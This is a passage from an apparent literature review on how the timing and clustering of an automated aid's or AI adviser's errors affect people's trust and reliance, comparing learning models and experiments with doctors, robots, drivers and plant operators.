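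People switched to the AI's answer more often when their last trust rating was higher. The correlation across trust levels was between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three groups. People with high trust also accepted more wrong advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

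These correlations are less direct evidence of carryover than they appear, because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled trials from everyone in a group. Suppose one doctor always rates the AI 9 and always accepts its advice, and another always rates it 3 and always rejects it. Pooling their trials would produce a perfect correlation, even though neither doctor's trust or reliance changed. Averaging within each trust level also removes much of the variation between individual decisions, which makes the correlations look stronger.

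A better test would use the AI's errors. Srinivasan and Thomason generated the errors at random and randomly assigned participants to one of ten sequences. Researchers could therefore test whether people accept the AI's advice more often just after it has been right than just after it has been wrong. If people accept it less often after an error, on problems of similar difficulty, stable differences between trusting and sceptical people can't be the reason. Ideally, different participants would see the same problem after an error and after a success.

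The doctors' results also show that reliance can differ greatly from belief. Even with high trust, they accepted only about a quarter of the wrong diagnoses, perhaps because they could spot many of them. Overreliance never fell below 60% in the 20-trial example, which assumed that people follow advice as often as they expect it to be right. If people can recognise some errors, an order effect should have the same direction but may be much smaller.

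### What a true primacy effect would look like

To show that first impressions matter beyond ordinary learning, researchers have to find an effect that neither rule can produce. Both rules predict lower average trust after early errors, and the beta-binomial rule also predicts a larger immediate drop after an early error, so these findings aren't enough.

Lower trust at the end of the session when the errors came first would be more informative. The beta-binomial rule predicts equal trust once two groups have seen the same number of successes and failures. The delta rule predicts higher trust in the early-error group, even if failures and successes have different learning rates. Suppose a block of errors multiplies the participant's belief by A, and a block of correct advice multiplies their doubt (1 minus the belief) by B, where A and B are between 0 and 1. The final belief is then higher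 with the errors first by (1 − A)(1 − B), which is always positive.

Participants would also have to see the outcome of every trial, whether or not they followed the advice, so that disengagement couldn't explain their low final trust.

A learning rule can produce this kind of primacy effect if the learning rate falls quickly enough. If a participant in the 20-trial example has a learning rate of 0.3 for the first five trials and 0.03 after that, the final belief is 0.63 with the errors first and 0.85 with the errors last. Some researchers might call this a first impression and others a change in learning rate, but the predicted behaviour is the same either way. The substantive disagreement is about whether people's learning rates fall faster than the accumulated evidence justifies.

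Some evidence conflicts with this view. In Manchon and colleagues' driving simulator, final trust was lower after an early zigzag than after a late one, the opposite of what the delta rule predicts, and the drivers could hardly have missed the car's later good performance. But the groups were small, so the result needs replication. Nourani and colleagues similarly found that students underestimated an AI after seeing its weaknesses first, although those students may simply have had lower expectations when they began to learn about its strengths.

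Experiments in which reliability changes gradually give conflicting results. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants received immediate feedback on their performance. The aid's initial reliability affected their trust, but trust didn't follow the changes in reliability in later blocks. A strong primacy effect would produce this pattern. However, trust fell in both groups, which neither a lasting first impression nor ordinary learning obviously explains.

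*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024) found no sign of ordinary learning or a lasting first impression. It compared two groups, 80 people in all, whose aid became either more reliable or less reliable over several blocks. Trust didn't differ between the groups or change across blocks, and the groups' ratings didn't diverge over the session. If participants could tell when the aid was wrong, ordinary learning should have moved the groups' trust in opposite directions, and a lasting first impression should have separated the groups from the start and kept them apart.

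Model comparisons haven't settled the question. Biswas and colleagues included first-impression models among the 18 they fitted to people's ratings. A model with no updating best described 36% of the sequences they classified, more than any other model. Next was a model in which people react differently to good and bad news. But each sequence had only ten trials. When the researchers simulated data from seven of the models and tried to identify which one had produced them, they succeeded 60% of the time for the no-updating model and at most 16% of the time for four of the others. People changed their ratings slightly more often on the first three trials of a task than later, which could reflect a falling learning rate, growing certainty or boredom.

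A stronger test would give one group its errors on trials 1 to 4 and another on trials 17 to 20, then measure trust after trial 20 and again after both groups had seen the same ten correct answers. The beta-binomial rule predicts equal trust in the two groups at both points. The delta rule with α = 0.1 predicts that trust will be higher in the early-error group, by 0.28 after trial 20 and by 0.10 after trial 30. With the falling learning rate in the example above, trust would be lower in the early-error group, by 0.22 after trial 20 and by 0.16 after trial 30.

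## Why early-error and late-error studies disagree

Kim, Yang and Zhang found in *When Algorithms Err* that early errors did the most lasting harm, but Sanchez found the lowest trust after late ones. Both can be right, because Kim, Yang and Zhang tracked people's behaviour after each error, while Sanchez asked for a single trust rating at the end of the session. Experiments also differ in how much good advice follows an error and whether participants can tell when the aid is wrong. Any of these differences could change which errors seem worse, even if people always reacted to errors the same way.

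### When researchers measured the effect

The table sorts the main experiments by what researchers measured, when they measured it and how much time people had to recover.

| Experiment | Measure | When measured | Time to recover from early error | Time to recover from late error | Worse timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Algorithms Err* | Reliance | After each error | Further trials | Further trials | Early |
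| Kahr and colleagues | Reliance | Throughout | Up to 13 cases | Fewer cases | Early |
| Kahr and colleagues | Trust | Throughout | Up to 13 cases | Fewer cases | Fell after both |
| Sanchez | Trust | Once, at the end | About half an hour | About 2 minutes | Late |
| Luebbers and colleagues | Trust | Once, at the end | Four better performances | None | Late |
| Freel and colleagues | Trust | Once, at the end | 13 images | None | Late, for severe errors |
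| Manchon and colleagues | Trust | At the end of the drive | About half an hour | Almost none | Early |

The three experiments in which late errors seemed worse all relied on a trust rating taken at the end, when people had had little or no time to recover from those errors. The same person could seem more affected by early errors on one measure and by late errors on another. In the earlier 20-trial calculation, the delta rule gave a lower average belief when the errors came first and a lower final belief when they came last.

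Ordinary recovery can account for the size of a late-error effect. Suppose participants in the experiment by Freel and colleagues followed the delta rule, with a starting belief of 0.70 and a learning rate of 0.1. After 14 images, their belief would be 0.91 if the single error came first and 0.83 if it came last. On a trust scale from 1 to 5, that difference would be 0.30. The actual difference was 0.26 for severe errors and almost zero for mild ones. The comparison is rough because a trust rating isn't a probability, but it gives no reason to think that the end of a sequence has extra influence.

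Ratings collected during a task can also suggest a primacy effect that may not exist. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) tracked people's trust as a robot handled a series of objects and reported that a success raised trust more when it came earlier. But the delta rule also predicts this, because people who already trust a robot have less room to trust it more.

We can't attribute the whole disagreement to when studies took their measurements, because timing is confounded with the choice of measure. Every end-of-session measurement in the table is a trust rating, and researchers measured reliance only during the session. If errors affect trust and reliance differently, that could explain the conflicting results just as well.

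### Trust and behaviour

When researchers have measured both trust and reliance in the same people, error timing has seemed to affect the two differently. In Kahr and colleagues' experiment, participants lost trust after both early and late errors, but their reliance fell significantly only after early ones. In *When the AI is wrong*, a Berlin student experiment with 197 participants, Mesters found significantly higher trust after an early error than after a late one but no significant difference in the weight of advice, perhaps because many participants hadn't noticed the errors.

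Researchers at Dalhousie University have run three experiments with aids that gradually improve or deteriorate. On each of 300 trials, participants judged whether a picture was slightly more blue or orange. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, with 50 trials at each level. For the other group, it fell from 100% to 50%. These experiments also compare early and late errors, because at those rates each aid makes 75 errors, but the improving aid makes 60 of them in the first half of the session and the deteriorating aid makes 60 in the second half.

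Holland, Perry and Neyedli, in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked participants for an answer before and after the advice and calculated how often they switched. Trust didn't differ between the group whose aid improved and the group whose aid deteriorated, but the switch rate rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the first group and fell by about 3 in the second. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was. The researchers concluded that people can change how much they depend on an aid without changing how much they trust it.

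However, switch rates can rise and fall with an aid's reliability even if people learn nothing about the aid. Suppose a participant's first answer is right 70% of the time. When they disagree with the aid, they switch 50% of the time if their first answer was wrong and 30% of the time if it was right, because they tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. With a 50% reliable aid, most disagreements occur because the aid is wrong, and the switch rate is 36%. With a perfect aid, every disagreement occurs because the participant is wrong, and the switch rate is 50%. The switch rate therefore rises by nearly 3 points per block even though the participant's habits never change. Since participants received no feedback, this explanation is at least as plausible as a change in how they treated the aid. Researchers could test it by calculating separate switch rates for right and wrong first answers.

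In the laboratory's earlier experiment, trust fell as the aid got worse, but it also kept falling as the aid improved, even after the aid had become perfect. One explanation, from Dalhousie University, is that people disengaged. Without feedback, those who ignored the aid couldn't discover that it was getting better. But they can't have ignored it completely, because their accuracy rose with its reliability.

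The researchers then tested another group, whose aid started at 70% reliability and was perfect from the fourth block. This time trust rose. This is weak evidence that starting with an aid no better than guessing does lasting damage, because during the first block people trusted the 70% reliable aid less than others had trusted the 50% reliable one. The researchers also recruited the new group separately instead of assigning people to the two aids at random.

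In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli gave participants feedback after every trial. Trust still didn't follow the aid's reliability. The group that started with a reliable aid had higher trust throughout the session.

| | Earlier experiment | Holland, Perry and Neyedli | Holland and Neyedli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 98, mostly from a student pool | 80 online workers | 80 online workers |
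| When advice appeared | Before the picture | After a first answer | After the picture |
| Feedback | None | None | After every trial |
| Trust as the aid improved | Fell | No significant change | No significant change |
| Trust as the aid deteriorated | Fell after a delay | No significant change | No significant change |
| Behaviour | Accuracy followed reliability | Switch rate and final accuracy followed reliability | Accuracy followed reliability |

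The last of the three experiments provides the best evidence of a primacy effect. By the final block, one aid was perfect and the other was no better than chance, so ordinary learning should have made people trust the perfect aid at least as much. The statistical test seems to treat each person's repeated ratings as independent, which overstates the evidence, but the difference between the groups would remain significant even on the least favourable assumption (p of about 0.03). The article's results show no significant change in trust across blocks, but its discussion mentions a decrease in both groups.

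Trust fell in the earlier experiment but not in the later two. Feedback alone doesn't explain this difference, because Holland, Perry and Neyedli also found stable trust without feedback. The earlier experiment differed from both later ones in its participants and in showing the advice before the picture.

### Whether people notice errors and improvements

An error can't directly reduce trust if nobody notices it, and good advice restores less trust if people can't tell it is good. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied both problems with 300 people, who decided whether an AI had correctly identified shapes or animals. Half the items were familiar, such as triangles or cats, and the rest were invented shapes or obscure animals. The AI was 80% accurate for the first ten trials, 20% for the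 next ten and 80% for the last ten. Participants received no feedback.

People correctly judged whether the AI was right for 99.7% of familiar shapes and 90.4% of familiar animals, but for only about half of unfamiliar items, no better than guessing. They used the AI's answers on familiar items to decide whether to believe it on unfamiliar ones. When the AI had just identified a familiar item correctly, the odds that they would agree with it on the next unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high. Someone who would otherwise agree half the time would then agree about 62% of the time.

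The effect of an error schedule depends on which items the aid gets wrong as well as when. Suppose an aid errs on trials 3 and 18 of a 20-trial session, and a participant can recognise only one of the errors. The participant experiences an early error if it is the one on trial 3 and a late error if it is the one on trial 18. Two laboratories could therefore use identical schedules and reach opposite conclusions because their hard items fell on different trials.

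People who can't judge all of an aid's advice should also take longer to regain trust. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale during the inaccurate phase. Among people who saw no apology or other message about the mistakes, it recovered only partly in the last phase, which included just five familiar items. Someone following the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, whose belief had fallen to 0.50, would reach 0.70 after five recognisable successes and 0.83 after ten. Counting trials since the last error can therefore overstate people's opportunity to regain trust when they can't judge the advice on some of those trials.

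Trust also depends on what people are told about the aid. Before the last phase, some participants read a message saying that the AI's model had been updated. Their final trust was about 0.7 points higher than that of participants who saw no message, and higher than trust had been before the mistakes, although the AI was equally accurate for everyone.

People who see an aid's every success and failure may still misjudge whether its reliability has changed. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a virtual robot arm sort objects into two bins. Each student pressed a button once they felt they understood how reliable the robot was. Its reliability then stayed the same or changed by 25 or 50 percentage points. The student kept watching until they felt confident about the new level, then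 reported an increase, a decrease or no change.

Students were right 67% of the time after a 50-point change and 48% of the time after a 25-point change. When nothing had changed, they were right 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options. They typically decided after watching the robot sort just five to seven objects. Students who watched longer tended to be more accurate.

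The task was harder than Furuya and colleagues suggest. When the robot's reliability rose from 50% to 75%, students recognised the increase half the time. The researchers calculate that someone who watched six attempts and reported an increase after at least four successes would have been right 83% of the time. But that person would also report an increase 34% of the time if the robot had stayed at 50%. The rule also assumes that the person knows the starting level exactly, whereas the students had to estimate it.

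These mistakes could help explain both the early-error and the late-error results. People who draw conclusions from half a dozen observations may take a few late errors as a sign that an aid has become worse, and they may also miss gradual improvements. In the Dalhousie experiments, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% meant only five more correct recommendations in 50 trials. If people don't notice such a change, their trust may stay low even though they aren't attached to their first impression.

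### Disagreements that remain

Some studies found that reliance dropped after early errors, while others found that late errors left trust low at the end of the experiment. Both findings can hold, because the studies measured different things and gave participants different amounts of time to recover. These differences don't explain why reliance stayed low after an early error in Kim, Yang and Zhang's study but recovered in Kahr and colleagues' study, because both measured reliance and continued to observe participants after the error. The size of the error, the task or the participants' control over how to use the advice might explain the difference, but no experiment has varied all three together.

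Final trust ratings also moved in opposite directions in Sanchez's experiment and Manchon and colleagues' driving experiment, although participants in both had about half an hour to recover from early failures. Sanchez's alarm made about ten errors over half an hour, whereas the car swerved frighteningly in a single episode. A frightening first experience may stay with people longer than a series of false alarms, though the driving groups were small.

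It is also unclear why trust did not follow reliability in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, while people's estimates did in the ship-classification experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. Both teams gave feedback after every trial and collected many ratings. The changes in reliability were mostly larger in the ship experiments, so people may have noticed them more easily. The questions also differed, as Hutchinson and colleagues asked how likely the next recommendation was to be right, whereas Holland and Neyedli asked whether people could trust the system.

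Whether a study asks about overall trust or about the reliability of each answer could matter a great deal. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2025) describes an experiment in which people rated both their overall trust in a language model and the reliability of each of its answers to trivia questions. After an error, trust recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings. A reliability rating can rise as soon as the next answer seems right, while a trust rating may still reflect the earlier mistake.

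### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could resolve much of this disagreement by varying an early error and a late error independently. Suppose a session has 65 trials. One group gets an error on trial 5, another on trial 35, a third on both and a fourth on neither. All other advice is correct, and everyone sees the right answer after each trial. The effect of an error at any point is the difference in reliance between a group that saw it and the matching group that didn't. Researchers would compare the early and late effects after each error has been followed by the same amount of correct advice, for example after trials 30 and 60, 25 trials after the respective errors.

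The two learning rules make different predictions for this design. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, an early or late error lowers belief by 10 percentage points compared with the no-error group. After 25 more correct trials, the difference is 0.7 points for both. Under the beta-binomial rule, starting from Beta(7, 3), the early error lowers belief by 6.7 points and the late error by 2.2. After 25 more correct trials, the difference is 2.5 points for the early error and 1.4 for the late error.

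If the early error's effect hardly faded over those 25 trials, neither of these predictions would fit, and the result would be good evidence of lasting damage. If the late error had the larger immediate effect, raised expectations would be a more likely explanation. The group with both errors would show whether an earlier failure reduces the effect of a later one. Both rules predict that it doesn't, so a smaller effect would support the view that the first failure is special.

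Researchers would need to record both trust and reliance on every trial. An estimation task would suit this better than a choice between two answers, because people can move their estimates towards the advice on almost every trial, whereas in a two-answer task they can switch only when they disagree with it. Asking people to rate their trust so often might make them more critical of the aid, so a randomly chosen half of each group could skip the ratings. If reliance followed the same course in both halves, the ratings probably had little effect.

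Researchers could test how much noticing an error matters by repeating the experiment without feedback for another randomly chosen set of participants. Comparing only the people who noticed each error could be misleading, because only the most attentive participants might notice a late error, and they may also react differently to mistakes.

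## Whether clustered errors do more harm than spread errors

Two schedules with the same number of errors can differ in whether the errors are consecutive or spread out. Some researchers expect clustered errors to do more harm, because several errors in a row suggest that the aid has broken down. Others expect people to get used to errors, so that the third in a row reduces trust less than the first.

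A cluster of errors can lower trust further than isolated errors do, even if each successive error in the cluster does less harm. Suppose the first error in a run lowers trust by 20 points, the second by 10 and the third by 5, and trust recovers fully between isolated errors. Three errors in a row then leave trust 35 points below its starting level, whereas isolated errors never take it more than 20 points below.

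Ordinary learning can also make clustered errors look more harmful than they are. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, an error leaves belief 10 percentage points lower than correct advice would have, and this gap shrinks by a tenth on each later trial. Three errors in a row therefore leave belief 27 points lower than three correct answers would have, while three errors 20 trials apart never leave it more than about 11 points lower. But if the session continues long enough, the total loss summed over trials is the same, spread over three small drops instead of one large one. A trust rating taken just after a cluster will therefore make clustering look harmful even if people treat every error alike.

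### Runs of faults in simulated plants

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment is an early source for the idea that repeated faults lose their effect. People supervised a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could run by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Some faults were one-off and others continued over many trials. Faults reduced trust mainly when they followed reliable running, and trust even began to rise during a long series of faults. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that both kinds of fault affected trust gradually, over several trials.

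Raeth and Reising (1998) report in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* that Lee and Moray's predictions of trust didn't improve when they went back more than one trial. One trial is enough to distinguish a fault that follows another fault from one that follows normal running. Operators had not necessarily forgotten older faults, because their trust on the previous trial could still reflect them.

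Trust may have risen during continuing faults because operators learned to work around them. People can learn to compensate for a fault that is the same on every trial, but they can learn much less from a run of wrong answers to different questions. The finding may therefore not apply to most advice-taking experiments.

Two later studies found that runs of malfunctions do more harm than separate ones. Itoh, Abe and Tanaka (1999), in *Trust in and use of automation*, found that continuous malfunctions significantly reduced operators' trust. Operators eventually stopped relying on the automation even in situations it could handle easily, and the longer the run, the longer this lasted.

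Separate malfunctions caused no significant decline in trust. After one or a few of them, some operators stopped relying on the automation for difficult operations, but trust returned quickly once the automation worked normally. Operators also seemed to become less sensitive to separate malfunctions as they experienced more of them, but they lost trust during a run of malfunctions. These results support both expectations.

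*Dynamics of Trust in Automated Systems Dependent on Occurrence Patterns of Malfunctions* (Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, 2000) provides the most direct test, because the researchers kept the total failure rate constant. Successive malfunctions reduced trust, while malfunctions at intervals had little effect. The researchers based this conclusion partly on behaviour, including how long operators took to decide and how often they intervened, rather than only on what people said about the system.

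A second experiment compared operators with different amounts of experience after a run of malfunctions. Experienced operators quickly regained trust, while less experienced operators' trust fluctuated before it settled. An experiment on newcomers may therefore exaggerate how long a cluster of errors would affect regular users.

### Clusters early, in the middle or late

A cluster of errors has to fall somewhere in the session, so its effect is easy to confuse with the effect of its position. In a 2023 experiment, Wang, Lu and colleagues addressed this problem by varying where the cluster fell. Participants worked with an automatic system that solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. Depending on the condition, the system made consecutive errors early, in the middle or late in the task, or made no consecutive errors. Its average reliability was the same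 in every condition.

Consecutive errors significantly reduced overall trust. Trust was also significantly lower with a late cluster than with no cluster. Wang and colleagues conclude that people judge the system mainly by its worst stretch and its ending, as the peak-end rule predicts. They advise developers to avoid consecutive errors, especially late in an interaction.

The comparison between a late cluster and no cluster doesn't isolate the effect of clustering. If the isolated errors in the no-cluster condition fell throughout the task, the late-cluster group saw more errors near the end. A recency effect could then explain that group's lower trust, even if consecutive errors had no special effect. Sanchez's comparison of late and spread errors has the same problem.

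The overall effect of consecutive errors is better evidence. Between them, the three clustered groups saw errors early, midway and late in the task, so averaging across them largely removes the effect of position. The delta rule predicts that their average trust at the end will be about the same as that of a group whose errors were spread evenly. If it was lower, people must have been reacting to the run of errors itself, or learning in a way that the simple delta rule doesn't capture.

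### How a second error could change someone's mind

The two-kernel delta rule is one possible explanation. Under this rule, people switch from a slowly updated belief to a quickly updated one when the two differ by more than a threshold.

Suppose the slow and fast beliefs both start at 0.90, their learning rates are 0.03 and 0.35, and the threshold is 0.30. The learning rates and threshold are close to the averages Strickland and colleagues estimated in several conditions, but the starting belief is somewhat higher than their average estimates, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. One error lowers the slow belief to 0.87 and the fast belief to 0.59. The gap is 0.29, just below the threshold, so the participant still reports 0.87. A second error in a row widens the gap to 0.47, and the reported belief drops to 0.38.

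If the aid gives one correct answer between the first error and the next, the gap shrinks to 0.15, but the table shows that the next error still does harm.

| Correct answers between the two errors | Slow belief after second error | Fast belief after second error | Gap | Reported belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
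| 3 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.86 |

For this participant, two errors count as a cluster if fewer than three correct answers separate them. Participants may experience errors as a breakdown even when researchers call them "spread" because no two are adjacent.

The result also depends on the starting belief. If both beliefs start at 0.95, a single error opens a gap just over 0.30, and the reported belief falls to 0.62. People who expect an almost perfect aid could therefore react to one error the way others react to two, which would look like a first failure effect.

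However, the collapse this mechanism produces is brief. After two consecutive errors, one correct answer closes the gap enough for the participant to return to the slow belief, at 0.85. After ten consecutive errors, two correct answers bring the reported belief back to 0.68, which is still well below 0.90 because the slow belief has fallen. But ten errors spread over a somewhat longer period would have lowered the slow belief almost as much. The two-kernel rule can therefore explain why trust drops sharply during a cluster, but not why operators would keep avoiding the automation long afterwards.

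Another model that Strickland and colleagues tested predicts a slower recovery. In this model, people keep their estimate until they have enough evidence that it is wrong. They then decide that the aid has changed and ignore everything before the change. Suppose an aid is right 50 times and then wrong four times. A participant who counts every trial thinks it is about 93% reliable. One who decides that the aid changed just before the errors, and starts again with an open mind (a Beta(1, 1) prior), thinks it is 17% reliable. After ten more correct answers, that participant's estimate is still only 69%, unless they decide that the aid has changed again or that it never changed.

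In one condition, this model best described as many as 37% of the students who had a clear best model. A cluster might therefore have a brief effect on some people and a lasting one on others. The effect could also last longer if people respond to a run of faults by taking over from the automation.

The reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues broadly fits the idea of a threshold, because people were more likely to change their rating of an AI when the latest result was further from what they had expected. But a threshold for moving the slider would produce the same pattern as a threshold for changing one's mind, and neither analysis compared consecutive errors with separated ones. Researchers could use the existing ship-classification data to compare ratings after two consecutive errors with ratings after two errors separated by several correct answers.

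### Repeated failures by a robot

Recent robot experiments show how hard it is to tell whether people are getting used to errors. In Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal's *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), 54 people each solved six puzzles with a robot, which failed during puzzles 2, 4 and 6. Each time, it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Eighteen people saw the same failure all three times, and the other 36 saw each kind once.

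Average trust was 6.66 on a seven-point scale after the first puzzle, which the robot completed without a failure. It fell to 5.69 after the first failure, then changed little after the second and third. This looks like habituation, but participants rated the robot only after the first puzzle and after each puzzle with a failure. Trust might have stayed near 5.7, so that later failures did not lower it. Or it might have returned to about 6.7 after each puzzle without a failure and then dropped by a point again. Ratings after puzzles 3 and 5 would have shown which happened.

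The experiment also tested whether different failures do more harm than the same failure repeated. They might, because they could suggest that the whole robot is unreliable rather than that it has one limited problem. Tabatabaei and colleagues found no significant difference in trust. People who had seen two different failures rated the robot as less intelligent than people who had seen the same one twice, but the difference was only just significant and had disappeared by the third failure.

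Trust fell more after a failure if the previous failure had been mild than if it had been severe. This resembles Lee and Moray's finding that the effect of a fault depends on what came before it. Researchers therefore need to match the types of error in clustered and spread schedules. Freezing bothered participants less than the other two failures, so a cluster with more freezes could seem less harmful for that reason alone.

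Tabatabaei and colleagues cite two other findings that suggest when people get used to failures. Alzahrani and colleagues found that trust in a humanoid robot grew over several sessions even though its error rate stayed constant. Nesset and colleagues found that the first failure reduced trust most, but that a repeated failure did more damage if the robot had promised to improve. People may tolerate errors they expect, and a promise to improve may lead them to expect fewer.

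### Success straight after a failure

Reassuring correct advice follows every error when errors are spread out, but only the last one when they are clustered. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, tested how much this reassurance matters with 326 people who watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. The researchers combined these answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

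The first video showed a failure, a failure followed immediately by a success, or only a success. The table shows the average change in the score after that video.

| First video | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Robot pushes the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Robot freezes | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Robot puts a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Robot bins a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
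| Robot bins a reusable flask | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | | +1.31 |

After the robot succeeded, scores didn't differ significantly between people who had first seen it fail and people who had seen only the success. This supports the idea that spread errors do little harm because each one is soon followed by good performance. However, nobody saw two failures in a row, so the experiment can't show whether clustered errors do more harm than the same errors spread out.

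The type of failure may matter as much as its timing. A failed grip lowered the score by 3.40 points, while binning the wrong object made little difference, partly because 42% of the people who saw the robot bin the flask thought it had succeeded. The overall difference between failure types narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.068). Even so, an experiment that compared two failed grips in a row with two misidentified objects far apart would reveal little about clustering, because the failures would differ in type as well as spacing.

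Everyone then watched two more videos in which the robot succeeded. Scores rose above their starting level in every group, but people who had first seen only a failure remained 0.70 points below the others. Violette and colleagues tested this difference to see whether failure has a lasting effect. But the failure-only group had seen two successes and everyone else three, which could explain some or all of the gap.

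### Breakdowns that last

A temporary breakdown of an aid is an extreme case of clustered errors. *The Impact of Algorithm Dysfunction on Human-algorithm Collaboration* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on such a breakdown in the logistics industry. The breakdown reduced workers' reliance on the algorithm and their joint performance with it. Neither effect disappeared completely after the algorithm recovered.

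This is valuable evidence that a breakdown can have lasting effects outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that the same number of failures spread over a longer period would have done less harm. A breakdown may also differ in kind from a run of wrong advice, because workers who temporarily lose an aid have to manage without it and may keep some of the habits they develop.

In a driving-simulator study, *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002) found a similar lack of recovery after a much shorter run. Eight drivers each completed 15 trials of about three minutes with a collision alarm that gave false alarms on trials 7 to 9. Trust fell during those trials and remained significantly below its earlier level over the last six. Drivers also continued to brake more slowly in response to genuine alarms.

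These results are weaker than they appear, because the analysis seems to treat all the trials as independent even though they came from only eight people. The study also had no group with three separate false alarms, so the lasting effect could be due to the number of errors rather than their clustering.

Another nine drivers got no alarm on three trials in a row when they needed one. The researchers report that this reduced trust more than the false alarms did, but the test statistic for this comparison is identical to one in their analysis of the false alarms, which suggests a misprint. If missed alarms do reduce trust more, a cluster of misses could seem more harmful than a series of spread false alarms even if clustering itself had no effect.

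### Lower trust and fewer commission errors

Clustered errors can reduce overreliance even when they harm trust more than spread errors do. In the logistics experiment, Du and colleagues found that the breakdown could encourage workers who had relied heavily on the algorithm to work harder at evaluating and improving its recommendations. Some of the reliance lost among those workers may have been overreliance.

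The two-kernel example shows how this could happen. Suppose the aid makes four errors, and the participant follows advice with a probability equal to their reported belief. If the errors come in a row, the participant's belief before the four errors is 0.90, 0.87, 0.38 and 0.25, in that order, so on average they follow 60% of the wrong advice. If three correct answers separate each error from the next, the belief is 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.86, and they follow 88% of it on average.

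Someone who becomes suspicious after two errors will still be suspicious if a third follows immediately. When errors are spread out, the person's trust has recovered by the time the next one occurs. A researcher would therefore conclude that clustering does more harm if they measured trust just after the last error, but that spreading does more harm if they counted commission errors.

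## Whether to fix or randomise where errors fall

Placing errors at random often produces unintended clusters. If four errors fall at random in 20 trials, at least two are adjacent about half the time. One alternative is a fixed script, in which the errors fall on the same trials for everyone, but the results may then depend on that script. Many researchers choose a method between these two.

### What a fixed script controls

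With a fixed script, all participants have received the same advice by any given trial. If one group sees explanations of the advice and another doesn't, a difference between them can't be due to one group happening to see more early errors. Researchers can also choose how much correct advice participants receive before the first error.

The drawback of a fixed order is that each error appears in only one position and often on only one case. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, showed 92 radiologists the same 15 mammograms in the same order. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each breast, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong. The radiologists' ratings were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Their mistakes closely followed the AI's, except on the tenth mammogram, where the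 AI rated the left breast too high and the radiologists on average did not. That case may have been easy to judge, or the radiologists may have become more careful by then. Nobody saw it in another position or with correct advice, so the two explanations can't be separated.

The radiologists' experiences also differed despite the fixed script. They had to click a button to see the AI's suggestions, and did so for only 84% of the mammograms.

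*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used five writing tasks, three of which contained one AI error each. The type of error differed between tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced participants' behaviour.

Results from one script may not hold for another. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, randomly assigned 68 nurses and physicians to one of two scripts. Each script had 21 fictional patients, with 10 correct and 11 wrong recommendations. Both scripts began with four correct recommendations and then two wrong ones, and the order of correct and wrong recommendations was the same until trial 8. With one script, trust fell by about 0.06 points per trial on a seven-point scale, or 1.1 points over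 the session. With the other, trust showed no clear trend. But the scripts also used different patients, and only the second had a 45-second time limit, so the order of errors may not explain the difference.

The effect of a difficult or implausible case can also look like an order effect. In the first of those groups, average trust fell from 5.4 on trial 4 to 3.6 on trial 5, when the first wrong recommendation appeared. Participants rated their trust before they learned whether the recommendation was correct, so they must have been reacting to the case or the recommendation itself, even though the drop resembles a first failure effect.

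### What random placement changes

Random placement breaks the link between errors and trial positions on average across participants, but individual participants then have very different histories. Four errors can fall in 20 trials in 4,845 equally likely ways (20 choose 4).

The chance of an error on trial 1 is 4/20, or 20%. For the first five trials to contain no errors, all four must fall in the other 15, and the chance of that is

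C(15,4) / C(20,4) = 1,365 / 4,845 = 28%.

To find the chance that at least two errors are adjacent, first count the schedules in which none are. Line up the 16 correct trials. There are 15 gaps between them and one space at each end, which makes 17 places for an error. If each place holds at most one error, no two errors can touch, so there are C(17,4) = 2,380 such schedules. The chance of at least one adjacent pair is therefore

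1 − C(17,4) / C(20,4) = 1 − 2,380 / 4,845 = 51%.

Out of 100 participants, about 20 would see the aid fail on the first trial, and 28 would see it succeed at least five times before its first error. After ten trials, about 42 would have seen two errors, four would have seen none, and four would have seen all the errors.

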